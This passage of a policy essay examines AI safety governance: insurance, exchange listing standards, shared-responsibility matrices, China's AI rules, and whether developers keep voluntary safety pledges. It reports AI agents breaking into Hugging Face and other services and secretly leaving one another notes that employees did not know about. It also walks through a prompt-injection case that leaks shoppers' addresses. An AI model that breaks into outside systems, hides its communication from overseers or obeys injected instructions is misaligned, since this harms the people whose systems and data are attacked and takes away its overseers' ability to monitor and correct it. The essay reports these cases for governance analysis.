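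Insurers can push a company towards safety by inspecting it, refusing to cover it until it adopts certain safeguards, making it pay the first part of any loss, or charging it less when it reduces its risk. They sometimes also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs outsiders $2 billion. An insurer that covered the whole amount would have to charge at least $20 million a year. If a new safeguard halved the chance of an accident, the insurer could reduce the premium by $10 million, and the developer would have good reason to adopt any safeguard that cost less than that. But if the policy paid at most $100 million, the same safeguard would reduce the premium by only about $500,000. In either case, the insurer would have no reason to offer a discount unless it could tell that the safeguard worked.

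Trout first asks whether companies would be too careless without insurance. They may be if an accident could cost more than they can pay, if they are racing for customers, if they expect a government rescue, or if their founders are overconfident. All of these seem plausible for frontier AI. Insurers have less to improve when a product harms its buyers, because customers already punish the seller by leaving. Trout therefore expects insurance to be most useful against rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders.

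Insurers have often failed to supervise their clients. Some have underpriced their policies to win business or failed to coordinate with one another. Others have encouraged clients to complete paperwork or hide information that could be used against them in court. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff draw a discouraging lesson from cybersecurity insurance, which companies have bought for years.

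Ordinary policies also tend to exclude catastrophes, so Trout doesn't expect the market to solve the problem by itself. He recommends a law requiring the few major developers to insure against catastrophic harm, preferably through a single specialised mutual, which is an insurer they own together. The law would forbid a developer from setting up an insurer of its own. A mutual's members would have a strong reason to watch one another, because each would share the cost of the others' accidents. American nuclear operators already insure their plants through a mutual. Trout thinks a broader requirement with low limits on payouts would be worse, since it would cover routine losses and do little about disasters.

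A single insurer would not be tempted to compete by being lenient, and it could afford expert staff. The companies it inspected would own it, as in a self-regulatory organisation, but they would have their own money at risk. Premiums would be hard to set because there is no history of AI catastrophes to base them on, so the insurer would depend on the same immature tests as everyone else. Its premiums would at least reveal how dangerous it thought each developer was.

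### Stock exchange rules

Investors could also demand outside checks. On 1 December 2026 the Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, announced that it had filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC. The standards would require an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, and public reporting, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026).

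The proposal is well timed because frontier developers are starting to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had filed the paperwork to do so by late October (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Unlike METR, an exchange can also refuse to list a company or remove it for breaking the rules. But a company that dislikes the exchange's standards can list on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq instead, as most large companies already do. The proposal would probably have little effect on frontier developers unless those exchanges adopted similar standards or the SEC required them of everyone.

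## The case for sharing responsibility among all parties, users included

Auditors and insurers can influence an AI company, but they play little part in how people use a model once it is on sale. A business decides which of its files the model can open, and an employee decides whether to trust the model's answer. People who favour shared responsibility would give each party, including users, the duties it is best placed to perform, instead of relying on one main supervisor.

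The hard part of sharing responsibility is deciding who does what, which *A Roadmap for Big Model* left open in 2022. Chinese officials and academics have since developed the idea of shared responsibility into national policy, and a coalition of technology companies has tried to list the tasks and name a party for each.

### Multi-party co-governance in China

Chinese policy documents use "multi-party co-governance" for arrangements in which the state, companies, industry bodies and the public all help control a risk. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a new pattern of co-governance in a policy on spreading AI through the economy. Science and Technology Daily's *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern to Promote the Safe and Orderly Development* (2025) outlines a plan for better laws, tools for reviewing content, guidance for important industries, and public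 education such as an "AI Security Week", but gives little detail on how to divide the work.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, gives developers, service providers and users their own responsibilities for safety, alongside government oversight, self-regulation and public scrutiny. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025 with more than 30 measures, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and whoever deploys it should check outside tools for vulnerabilities. The framework also advises users to keep sensitive data out of their prompts and not to overuse the system. Another Chinese document, the "Trustworthy AI White Paper", brings in insurers to compensate for losses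 from AI accidents, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The parties to this arrangement have unequal power. Under the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the state decides which content is harmful, including content that damages "the nation's image". Companies must report to the authorities any users who break the law. Chinese companies have also made their own safety pledges, but co-governance mostly adds helpers to state supervision without shifting authority away from the state.

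The helpers don't yet work together well. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, drafted one of those pledges. Its January 2026 review of the system, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, found that companies had no common platform for sharing information about vulnerabilities and incidents, so most faced each new risk without the benefit of others' experience. They also had no agreed procedure for reporting and repairing risks. Some risks kept spreading because a company assessed them late or fixed them only partly.

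### A matrix borrowed from cloud computing

The other version of shared responsibility comes from cloud computing, where businesses rent computers and software from a provider. An organisation that runs everything on its own premises is wholly responsible for security. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* explains that some security tasks pass to the provider when the organisation moves to the cloud. The organisation keeps most of the tasks if it rents bare servers, but hands most of them over if it rents a finished application.

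In May 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, adapted this model to AI, with contributors including Anthropic, Meta, Cisco and IBM. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. Tables list the tasks within the layers and each party's role in them. One party is "accountable", meaning it answers for the result. Another may be "responsible", meaning it does the work, and the rest give support or are not involved.

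Sharing responsibility is meant to stop the parties from blaming one another after a failure while nobody fixes the problem. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) describes this familiar pattern, in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its tenant, and the application team blames the model.

Suppose an online shop uses an AI assistant to answer questions about orders. An attacker types instructions that make the model ignore its limits, a technique called prompt injection, and the assistant reveals other shoppers' addresses. CoSAI works through a similar leak. The table below applies its assignments of responsibility to the shop, and the last column adds what each party would need from the others.

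| Task | Accountable party | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Test how easily prompt injection works on the model, and document known weaknesses | Model provider | Reports of attacks that succeed in real use |
| Keep each business's systems separate, so that a break-in cannot spread | Cloud platform | Correct settings |
| Check what goes in, filter what comes out, and limit what the assistant can read | Company that builds the assistant | The model's documented weaknesses, and the shop's rules on data |
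| Classify the data and decide which of it the assistant may use | Shop | An explanation of what the assistant needs |
| Decide what the assistant may promise, and when a person takes over | Shop | Controls that enforce those limits |
| Keep a plan for responding to a leak | Shop | Logs and early warning from every supplier |

In this leak, the model followed the attacker's instructions, and the company that built the assistant had let it read addresses it didn't need for the conversation. A different party is responsible for each failure, and each needs a different fix. The model provider probably can't prevent every prompt injection, but it can report honestly how often they succeed, so the builder can plan for those that do.

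The row about promises comes from a case in which a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. CoSAI thinks nobody at the airline had clearly taken charge of what the chatbot was allowed to promise.

The division of responsibility also changes with the system's autonomy, which CoSAI grades on six levels. When a person starts every action, that person or their organisation is accountable for what the system does. Once an agent carries out whole tasks under supervision, accountability for its behaviour moves to the application's developer, though the organisation using the agent must still set its boundaries. On this scale, the company behind Cursor would have been accountable for much of what its agent did at PocketOS, and PocketOS for the access it gave the agent. Dividing responsibility this way would also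 have meant naming someone responsible for the backups, which might have been the most useful step.

But a matrix like this is only guidance unless a supplier accepts it in a contract, and a small shop cannot dictate terms to the developer of a frontier model. Some of those developers also helped write the framework, so a buyer should treat its assignments of responsibility as a starting point for negotiation.

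### What users can fairly be asked to do

ShanShan Pa, writing for ISACA, an association of IT auditors and governance professionals, compares the model provider to a car manufacturer, the platform to a dealership and the user to the driver. Just as drivers have to obey the law and watch the road, users should control what they put into a system and check what comes out, especially when the stakes are high.

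The comparison with drivers fits some users better than others. A driver has passed a test and can see the road, but someone using a chatbot may see only a confidently worded paragraph, with no sign of which sentence is wrong.

Lawful use is the easiest duty to defend because it takes no technical knowledge and often only the user knows what the output is for. On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that users may be liable if they deliberately use prompts to make a system produce content that infringes someone's rights. The word "deliberately" is important because it protects a person whose innocent question produces a false accusation against a neighbour. A user's liability shouldn't automatically clear the company. Wu (2026) argues in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence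 Torts* that providers may be liable even when a user's conduct directly caused the harm.

Users' duty to check AI output should depend on their ability to do so as well as on the stakes. The Opinions require anyone who prepares a court filing with AI to verify the laws and cases it cites and to disclose the use of AI. A lawyer can reasonably be expected to check the citations because lawyers have the training and access to the original judgments. A patient who asks a chatbot about the dose of a medicine may have even more at stake, but usually can't tell a plausible wrong number from the right one. Making that patient responsible for checking would protect the company without helping the patient.

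Users' reports are useful because users are often the first to notice a fault, and CoSAI includes reporting among their responsibilities. Reporting can be part of an employee's job, but for a consumer it is better treated as a right, since few people will keep writing to a company that never replies.

Liu and Ma (2025) make a similar distinction in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*, an article on users' duty of care. They start from a general freedom to use AI. Ordinary users would normally have to label AI-generated content and review the results. A business that uses AI to serve consumers or handle personal information would also owe people disclosure and explanations. Professional users whose work creates high risks would have the heaviest duties, such as managing those risks, controlling the quality of their input data and keeping the system up to date.

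Even the duty to review results seems too strict for consumers if it means more than common sense. Zhou Jiahai, head of the research office of China's Supreme People's Court, said of consumer protection: "We cannot expect every consumer to become an expert at spotting deception" (quoted in *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes*). CoSAI's tables blur the difference between consumers and organizations by putting both in a single column, "End User/Organization". Both are therefore accountable for tasks such as managing who has access to the system, which a bank can do but its customers can't.

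These duties are reasonable only if users know that they are dealing with AI, what the system is meant for, where it tends to fail and what happens to the data they enter. The Interim Measures cover some of this by requiring providers to publish the intended users and uses of a service and to help users understand the technology. Providers must also offer an easy way to complain, publish their procedure and time limits for handling complaints, and tell people the outcome. Users can also complain to the authorities, which helps when the company is the problem.

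A complaints system can also protect the company. In November 2025 a Shanghai court held a user liable for copyright infringement but cleared the AI platform, partly because the platform had a complaint mechanism, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). This gives platforms a good reason to set one up, but the incentive would be better if courts also considered how quickly anyone acts on the complaints and whether reports of a fault in the model reach the company that can retrain it.

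### China's 2023 rules as a test

The Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Research and internal company use are exempt. Providers must use lawful training data, protect personal information and take effective measures against discrimination at every stage, from designing the algorithm to running the service. If they find illegal content, they must stop and remove it, correct the model and report the matter.

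An earlier draft of China's generative AI rules was stricter with providers, requiring them to ensure that their training data was accurate and to prevent illegal content from appearing again within three months. The final text requires only "effective measures" to improve the data, and drops both the three-month rule and the draft's specific fines of up to 100,000 yuan. Sun and Zeng, who compare the two versions in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, think feedback from industry and legal experts explains several of the changes. The final text also gives users a duty not to create banned content. Providers must sign agreements with registered users about each side's rights and obligations, but Sun and Zeng point out that providers can't use these agreements to pass all their liability on to users.

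The drafters considered how to divide duties between companies and users, but gave much less thought to how to divide them among companies. The Measures call any organisation or individual that offers a generative AI service a "provider", even if it only connects an app to someone else's model.

Pi (2024) points out in *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance* that a company that builds ChatGPT into its own app becomes a provider, and must take measures against discrimination in the choice of training data. But it didn't choose the data, can't see them and has no access to the decisions behind the model's design. China's earlier rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or altered media), in force since January 2023, separate the companies that offer a service from those that supply the technology. Pi would bring this distinction back, and worries that strict duties could otherwise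 fall on start-ups instead of the large firms that own the models.

The single category has some merit because it gives the regulator one company to contact and gives that company a reason to choose its supplier carefully. But this works only if the company can get information from the supplier or switch to another, and a start-up often can't do either.

Since Pi wrote, apps that call an already filed model have begun registering separately with local offices. By 28 February 2026, 796 services had completed the full filing and 481 apps or functions had registered, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. The change makes the paperwork more sensible, but it doesn't let an app's owner see inside the model. In January 2026 CAICT still found that firms building on other companies' models could only add safeguards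 or outside knowledge afterwards, and could not effectively prevent risks that came from the model itself.

The court's Opinions may help these firms more. Zhao explains that someone who sues over harm from AI must normally prove that the defendant was at fault, and that judges should consider how far each party could foresee and control the risk. A firm that could not inspect the model could therefore have a reasonable defence. However, the Opinions guide judges in lawsuits and do not change the duties that regulators enforce.

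Newer rules seem to have repeated the old mistake. Five government agencies wrote interim measures, in force since 15 July 2026, on AI services that imitate human companions. The largest developers began switching off their AI characters before that date, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Китай ужесточает контроль над ИИ* (2026). Dong and Wang (2026) object in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the measures still leave the regulated party's position unclear. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers, much as Pi did for generative AI in general.

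### When everyone shares a duty

If the developer, the platform, the business and the user must all "ensure safety", each can assume that another will catch the fault. After an accident, each can show that it was only one cause among several. Sharing responsibility more widely could therefore leave the public less protected, because each added party gives the others someone else to blame.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. Many people contribute to a public decision in different ways, so it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. One official drafts a proposal, another approves the money and a third carries it out. Nobody's part looks bad enough to deserve serious blame, even if the policy is a disaster. AI adds a further difficulty because the contributors work for separate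 companies, which keep secrets from one another and have lawyers to defend them.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they could know what it would do and could control it. A machine that learns from experience may act in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that there might then be nobody who meets these conditions. Adding more parties wouldn't help, since none of them could have predicted the behaviour either.

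In practice somebody usually does get the blame. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that it is often the nearest human operator, who may have had little control. She named the idea after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The death of Elaine Herzberg is probably the best-known example. On the night of 18 March 2018 she was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a self-driving Uber test car hit her. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if the system failed.

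The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, and had cut the operators in each car from two to one. The board gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of operators, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

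In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was at fault, and Elish's argument is consistent with that. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a mostly self-driving car for hours at a time, and people are known to lose concentration in such jobs. An office worker told to "check all output" is in a similar position if the system produces more than anyone could read carefully.

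### Naming one party for each duty

Supporters of the matrix reply that sharing responsibility among many parties is a problem only when they all hold the same vague duty. CoSAI's principle is that there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity". Under that principle, Uber's developers would answer for software that didn't account for people crossing there, and its managers for switching off the emergency brake without an adequate substitute. Someone would also answer for keeping operators alert. Vasquez would still answer for looking at her phone, but that would not excuse the others.

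Thompson would probably have accepted much of this. He argued that officials could be held responsible for what each had personally contributed.

Named duties also narrow Matthias's gap. A developer can't predict everything a model will do, but it can decide how thoroughly to test it, whether to monitor it and when to withdraw it. If a company had a duty to look for a problem, saying it couldn't have known is a poor excuse. Companies also can't close the gap by blaming the machine, at least in China, where the Opinions do not treat AI as a responsible party.

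Elish's objection is harder to answer because the operator in Tempe had a clearly assigned duty. Assigning someone a task doesn't give them the time, information or power to do it. A fair matrix would need a rule that nobody receives a duty without the means to perform it. Giving duties to Pi's app company or to the patient with the chatbot would break that rule.

CoSAI doesn't fully follow its own principle either. In its overview of who does what under different kinds of cloud service, 11 of the 20 entries for customers include the word "Shared". CoSAI defines the term as separate obligations that complement each other, and its detailed tables name one accountable party for each task. But for the most autonomous agents, the agent's provider and the application's developer share accountability for the agent's behaviour. People supervise these agents least, so a clear division of accountability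 would be most valuable for them.

Duties that never overlap can also leave gaps. As Reed and colleagues observed, some risks appear only when separately built parts are combined, and a list that goes part by part will tend to omit them. Overlap is sometimes useful because a second check can catch what the first missed. One party can be responsible for a task while others are still required to check it.

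Somebody also has to be responsible for whatever the list leaves out. For a finished product, the deployer seems the best choice, because it decides which parts to combine and can refuse to launch. But it could fulfill that responsibility properly only if its suppliers had to tell it about known weaknesses and changes to the model. In most places, a small deployer still has to negotiate for that information.

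## Do companies keep promises that no law enforces?

Self-supervision protects the public only if companies keep their promises even when nobody can punish them for breaking them. AI companies have made such promises since 2023, so there is now a record to check. They have generally kept promises that required little sacrifice better than those that required more, although OpenAI slowed down an important model in August 2026 roughly as its own rules required.

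### The White House commitments

The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers the commitments that 16 companies made in 2023 and 2024. It turns the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find flaws. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements, since it is hard to say whether a company has kept a promise to work on "advancing privacy".

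The average company scored 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that joined that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal business was already closer to meeting the commitments. If so, some of the high scores reflect what companies would have done anyway.

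Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%. That figure is inflated because companies that don't generate such content got the points automatically, but the eight that do still averaged 84%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero. They also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%.

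These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company could guard its model weights well and say nothing about it, partly because the details would help thieves. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

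Public reporting is the exception, because the companies had promised to disclose this information. Every company described what its model could do, which also helps to advertise the model. But Wang and colleagues did not find adequate reports from OpenAI, the top scorer, on its main model's limitations or suitable uses.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 made a promise that is easier to check because it had a deadline. Their safety frameworks were due before the next summit in early 2025, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Four more companies joined later.

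By December 2025, about ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its own devices. This is disappointing, because a company could keep the promise by writing a document. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had complied. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* was still urging two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), to publish a framework.

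Many of the published frameworks are also too vague to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the scores cover only what the companies wrote down. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54%, so impossible criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

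Stelling and colleagues found that companies often use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing their most important decisions, including whether to pause development. No company scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has broken a promise this vague.

The Safety Index grades a wider range of practices. Seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got Cs, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades depend a lot on who is grading. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks, that several reviewers share its concerns, and that four of the companies did not answer its survey. Mistral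 objected that the method penalises open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

The reviewers also accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening or dropping promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anyone can check this accusation against the companies' own documents.

### Anthropic's changing promises

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has the longest history. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter level of safeguards called ASL-3, which includes automatic filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. In its February 2026 review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said that the policy had made it develop better filters and that it had added safeguards when it wasn't sure a model had crossed a threshold. This is good evidence that a voluntary rule can change what a company does, at least when complying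 isn't too burdensome.

Anthropic has also admitted to small failures. According to its policy updates page, it disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It deserves credit for the disclosure, since outsiders would probably never have found out. But Anthropic itself judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it then extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

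Anthropic narrowed the security requirements for ASL-3 in the same month that it activated the level. The requirements already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, though some observers thought the company was weakening its commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that no outside body could object to the changes or demand a justification.

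Anthropic made the biggest change to its policy on 24 February 2026. It had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if necessary. The new version dropped that language and moved some of the most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

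Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly. One company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

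Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, show that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because since the second version a clause had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund disliked the change in v3.0 at first but came to think it was better for Anthropic to be honest than to retain commitments it wouldn't follow. They also welcome the new Risk Reports, which explain why Anthropic has decided to go ahead with its models, and note that the company had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

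Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, made a similar defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding [itself] to the mast". Many outsiders had that impression, and Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

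Anthropic probably stayed within the letter of its policy. That doesn't much help anyone who was relying on the pause, because the company removed the promise before it had to decide whether to keep it. Its explanation is also a reason not to rely on self-supervision. If even a company that takes these risks seriously can't justify stopping alone, there is little reason to trust a promise to do so.

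### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI loosened its framework earlier, in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025), but the revision allowed it to release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company explained that safety would depend increasingly on real-world safeguards as models became more capable. That is a reasonable view, and the old rule would also have become very expensive to keep.

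The revised framework faced its most serious test with the model Astra. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. At that level, the framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, until 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later.

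According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI said the new controls would increase the computing power needed for parts of its training by an average of 20%. Of all the cases so far, this one most strongly supports self-supervision, because a leading developer delayed valuable work at a threshold it had set for itself.

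However, the pause came just after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-ins, but nobody can know whether the framework would have led to the pause without the embarrassment. Smaller training runs soon resumed under stricter controls, and OpenAI itself decided when the danger was under control. On 18 August, it said it was rewriting the framework now that its models were reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

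### Responsible Care: a pledge without penalties

Older industries have longer records of voluntary promises. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the chemical industry's reputation. Five years later the industry's main American trade association started Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow common codes on pollution and safety. At first the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalties.

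In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared how quickly about 1,500 chemical companies, inside and outside the programme, reduced their toxic emissions. They controlled for plant size and product type, as Lenox explained in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Members improved, but more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

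*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three problems with self-regulation programmes. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from joining, because membership makes it look better. Once it has joined, it can save money by not doing the work the programme requires. It also benefits from the industry's better reputation, even if other members paid for the improvement.

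Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so the comparison can't prove that the programme slowed any company's improvement. But membership was a poor guide to which companies were improving fastest, and a customer or government that treated the programme's logo as evidence of progress would have been misled.

After some initial resistance, the industry added outside verification and a system for disciplining members that failed to comply. King reports in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that later research suggests these changes helped.

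### How the nuclear industry policed itself

In 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants set up a much stricter system under a new body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the companies' fear that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

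INPO sends teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, to spend days watching the operators at each plant and then grade the plant. It shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, so a badly run company is embarrassed in front of peers whose opinion it values. The grades can also affect what the company pays Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer.

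If this pressure fails, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, can still close a plant. It closed Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after operators were caught sleeping on duty. INPO had warned the owner about the plant for years. Trout recounts that INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by leaking damaging information to the Commission.

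Trout calls the industry "unusually effective" at regulating itself, but doesn't attribute this entirely to insurance. Plant operators already had liability insurance before Three Mile Island, and it didn't prevent the accident. The Commission also tightened its rules afterwards, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. INPO's inspection reports are confidential, so the public has to trust that the people who see them will act.

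### Does AI meet the same conditions?

Both industries had suffered a disaster and wanted to repair their reputation. They differed most in whether anyone inspected the members and what happened to those that did badly. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) finds a similar pattern in a mathematical model where competing developers choose whether to promise to act safely. In the model, the promises benefited society when other developers or an institution punished those who broke them.

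| Condition | Responsible Care at first | INPO | Frontier AI in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Well over a hundred | Several dozen | Six under the Joint Commitment, with important developers outside it |
| Shared reputation | Strong after Bhopal | Very strong | Partial |
| Visible conduct | Members reported on themselves | Experts from other plants inspected | Mostly self-reported; first audits still to come |
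| Real sanctions | None in practice | Peer pressure, insurance costs, resort to the regulator | None announced in the Joint Commitment; small fines under state law |
| Credible public threat | Environmental regulators, with little connection to the programme | A regulator that could close plants | EU recalls and US export controls, with no direct link to the pledges |

AI does well on the number of firms, although the six signatories can't discipline a developer that never signed.

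AI companies' reputations are only partly shared. The break-in at Hugging Face led to more scrutiny of every frontier developer, and Anthropic soon disclosed similar incidents of its own. But a customer who loses confidence in OpenAI can switch to Anthropic or Google. Nuclear companies in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers to one another.

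This difference may be the most serious obstacle to copying INPO. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, lists five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety: they trust one another, they have a lot to gain if everyone cooperates, they have a lot to lose if nobody does, they have little to lose from keeping their word when others don't, and they have little to gain from breaking it. Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause promise was, in effect, that it had too much to lose if it alone kept its word.

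It is hard to see what AI agents are doing, even from inside the company that runs them. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents left one another secret notes on a message board for months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that employees didn't know the board existed. An inspector can watch a nuclear operator fall asleep, but may need the company's own monitoring software to observe thousands of agents. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring suggest that outsiders can still find weaknesses if they get enough access.

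Sanctions are the weakest point. California can now fine large developers that break their own frameworks. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation, and a company can also revise a promise before breaking it. No insurer or industry body can yet penalize a frontier developer for a bad inspection result.

The threat of government action became much more credible in 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and the EU gained the power to order recalls. But INPO could take a specific finding to a regulator that knew how to act on it, whereas the Joint Commitment doesn't call for auditors to report a failed control to anyone outside the company.

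Two industries are a small sample, and reasons for success are easy to find in hindsight. Still, the AI industry's arrangements look more like early Responsible Care than INPO. The audits due under the Joint Commitment would bring them closer to the later, improved version if somebody also disciplined the companies that failed them.

### What to look for in 2027

The auditors' findings will be the first important evidence. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done. For the Joint Commitment, that would be the end of March 2027. A useful report would list the controls that failed and what the company did about them. Six short statements that everything was satisfactory would prove very little, especially if each company had chosen and paid its own auditor.

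A delayed release would be stronger evidence. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring doesn't work, and the company holds back a finished model for two months while a competitor releases one. That would show that an outside finding can outweigh a commercial interest. The Astra case doesn't show this, because OpenAI made all the judgements itself. One such delay wouldn't prove that companies usually behave this way, but several at different companies would make the argument for self-supervision much stronger.

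Researchers could also run a simple version of King and Lenox's comparison by checking whether the six signatories improve their controls faster than Amazon and Microsoft, which didn't sign. Eight companies are too few for reliable statistics, and Amazon and Microsoft have made promises of their own, but a large difference would still be informative.

The case for self-supervision would be much weaker if a company missed a deadline without consequences, released a model despite an auditor's objection, or weakened a threshold shortly before a model reached it. OpenAI's rewritten framework will be an early test, because it will show whether the company still promises to halt development when a model becomes Critical, now that it knows what it loses by halting.

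## How to write supervision measures while the technology is changing fast

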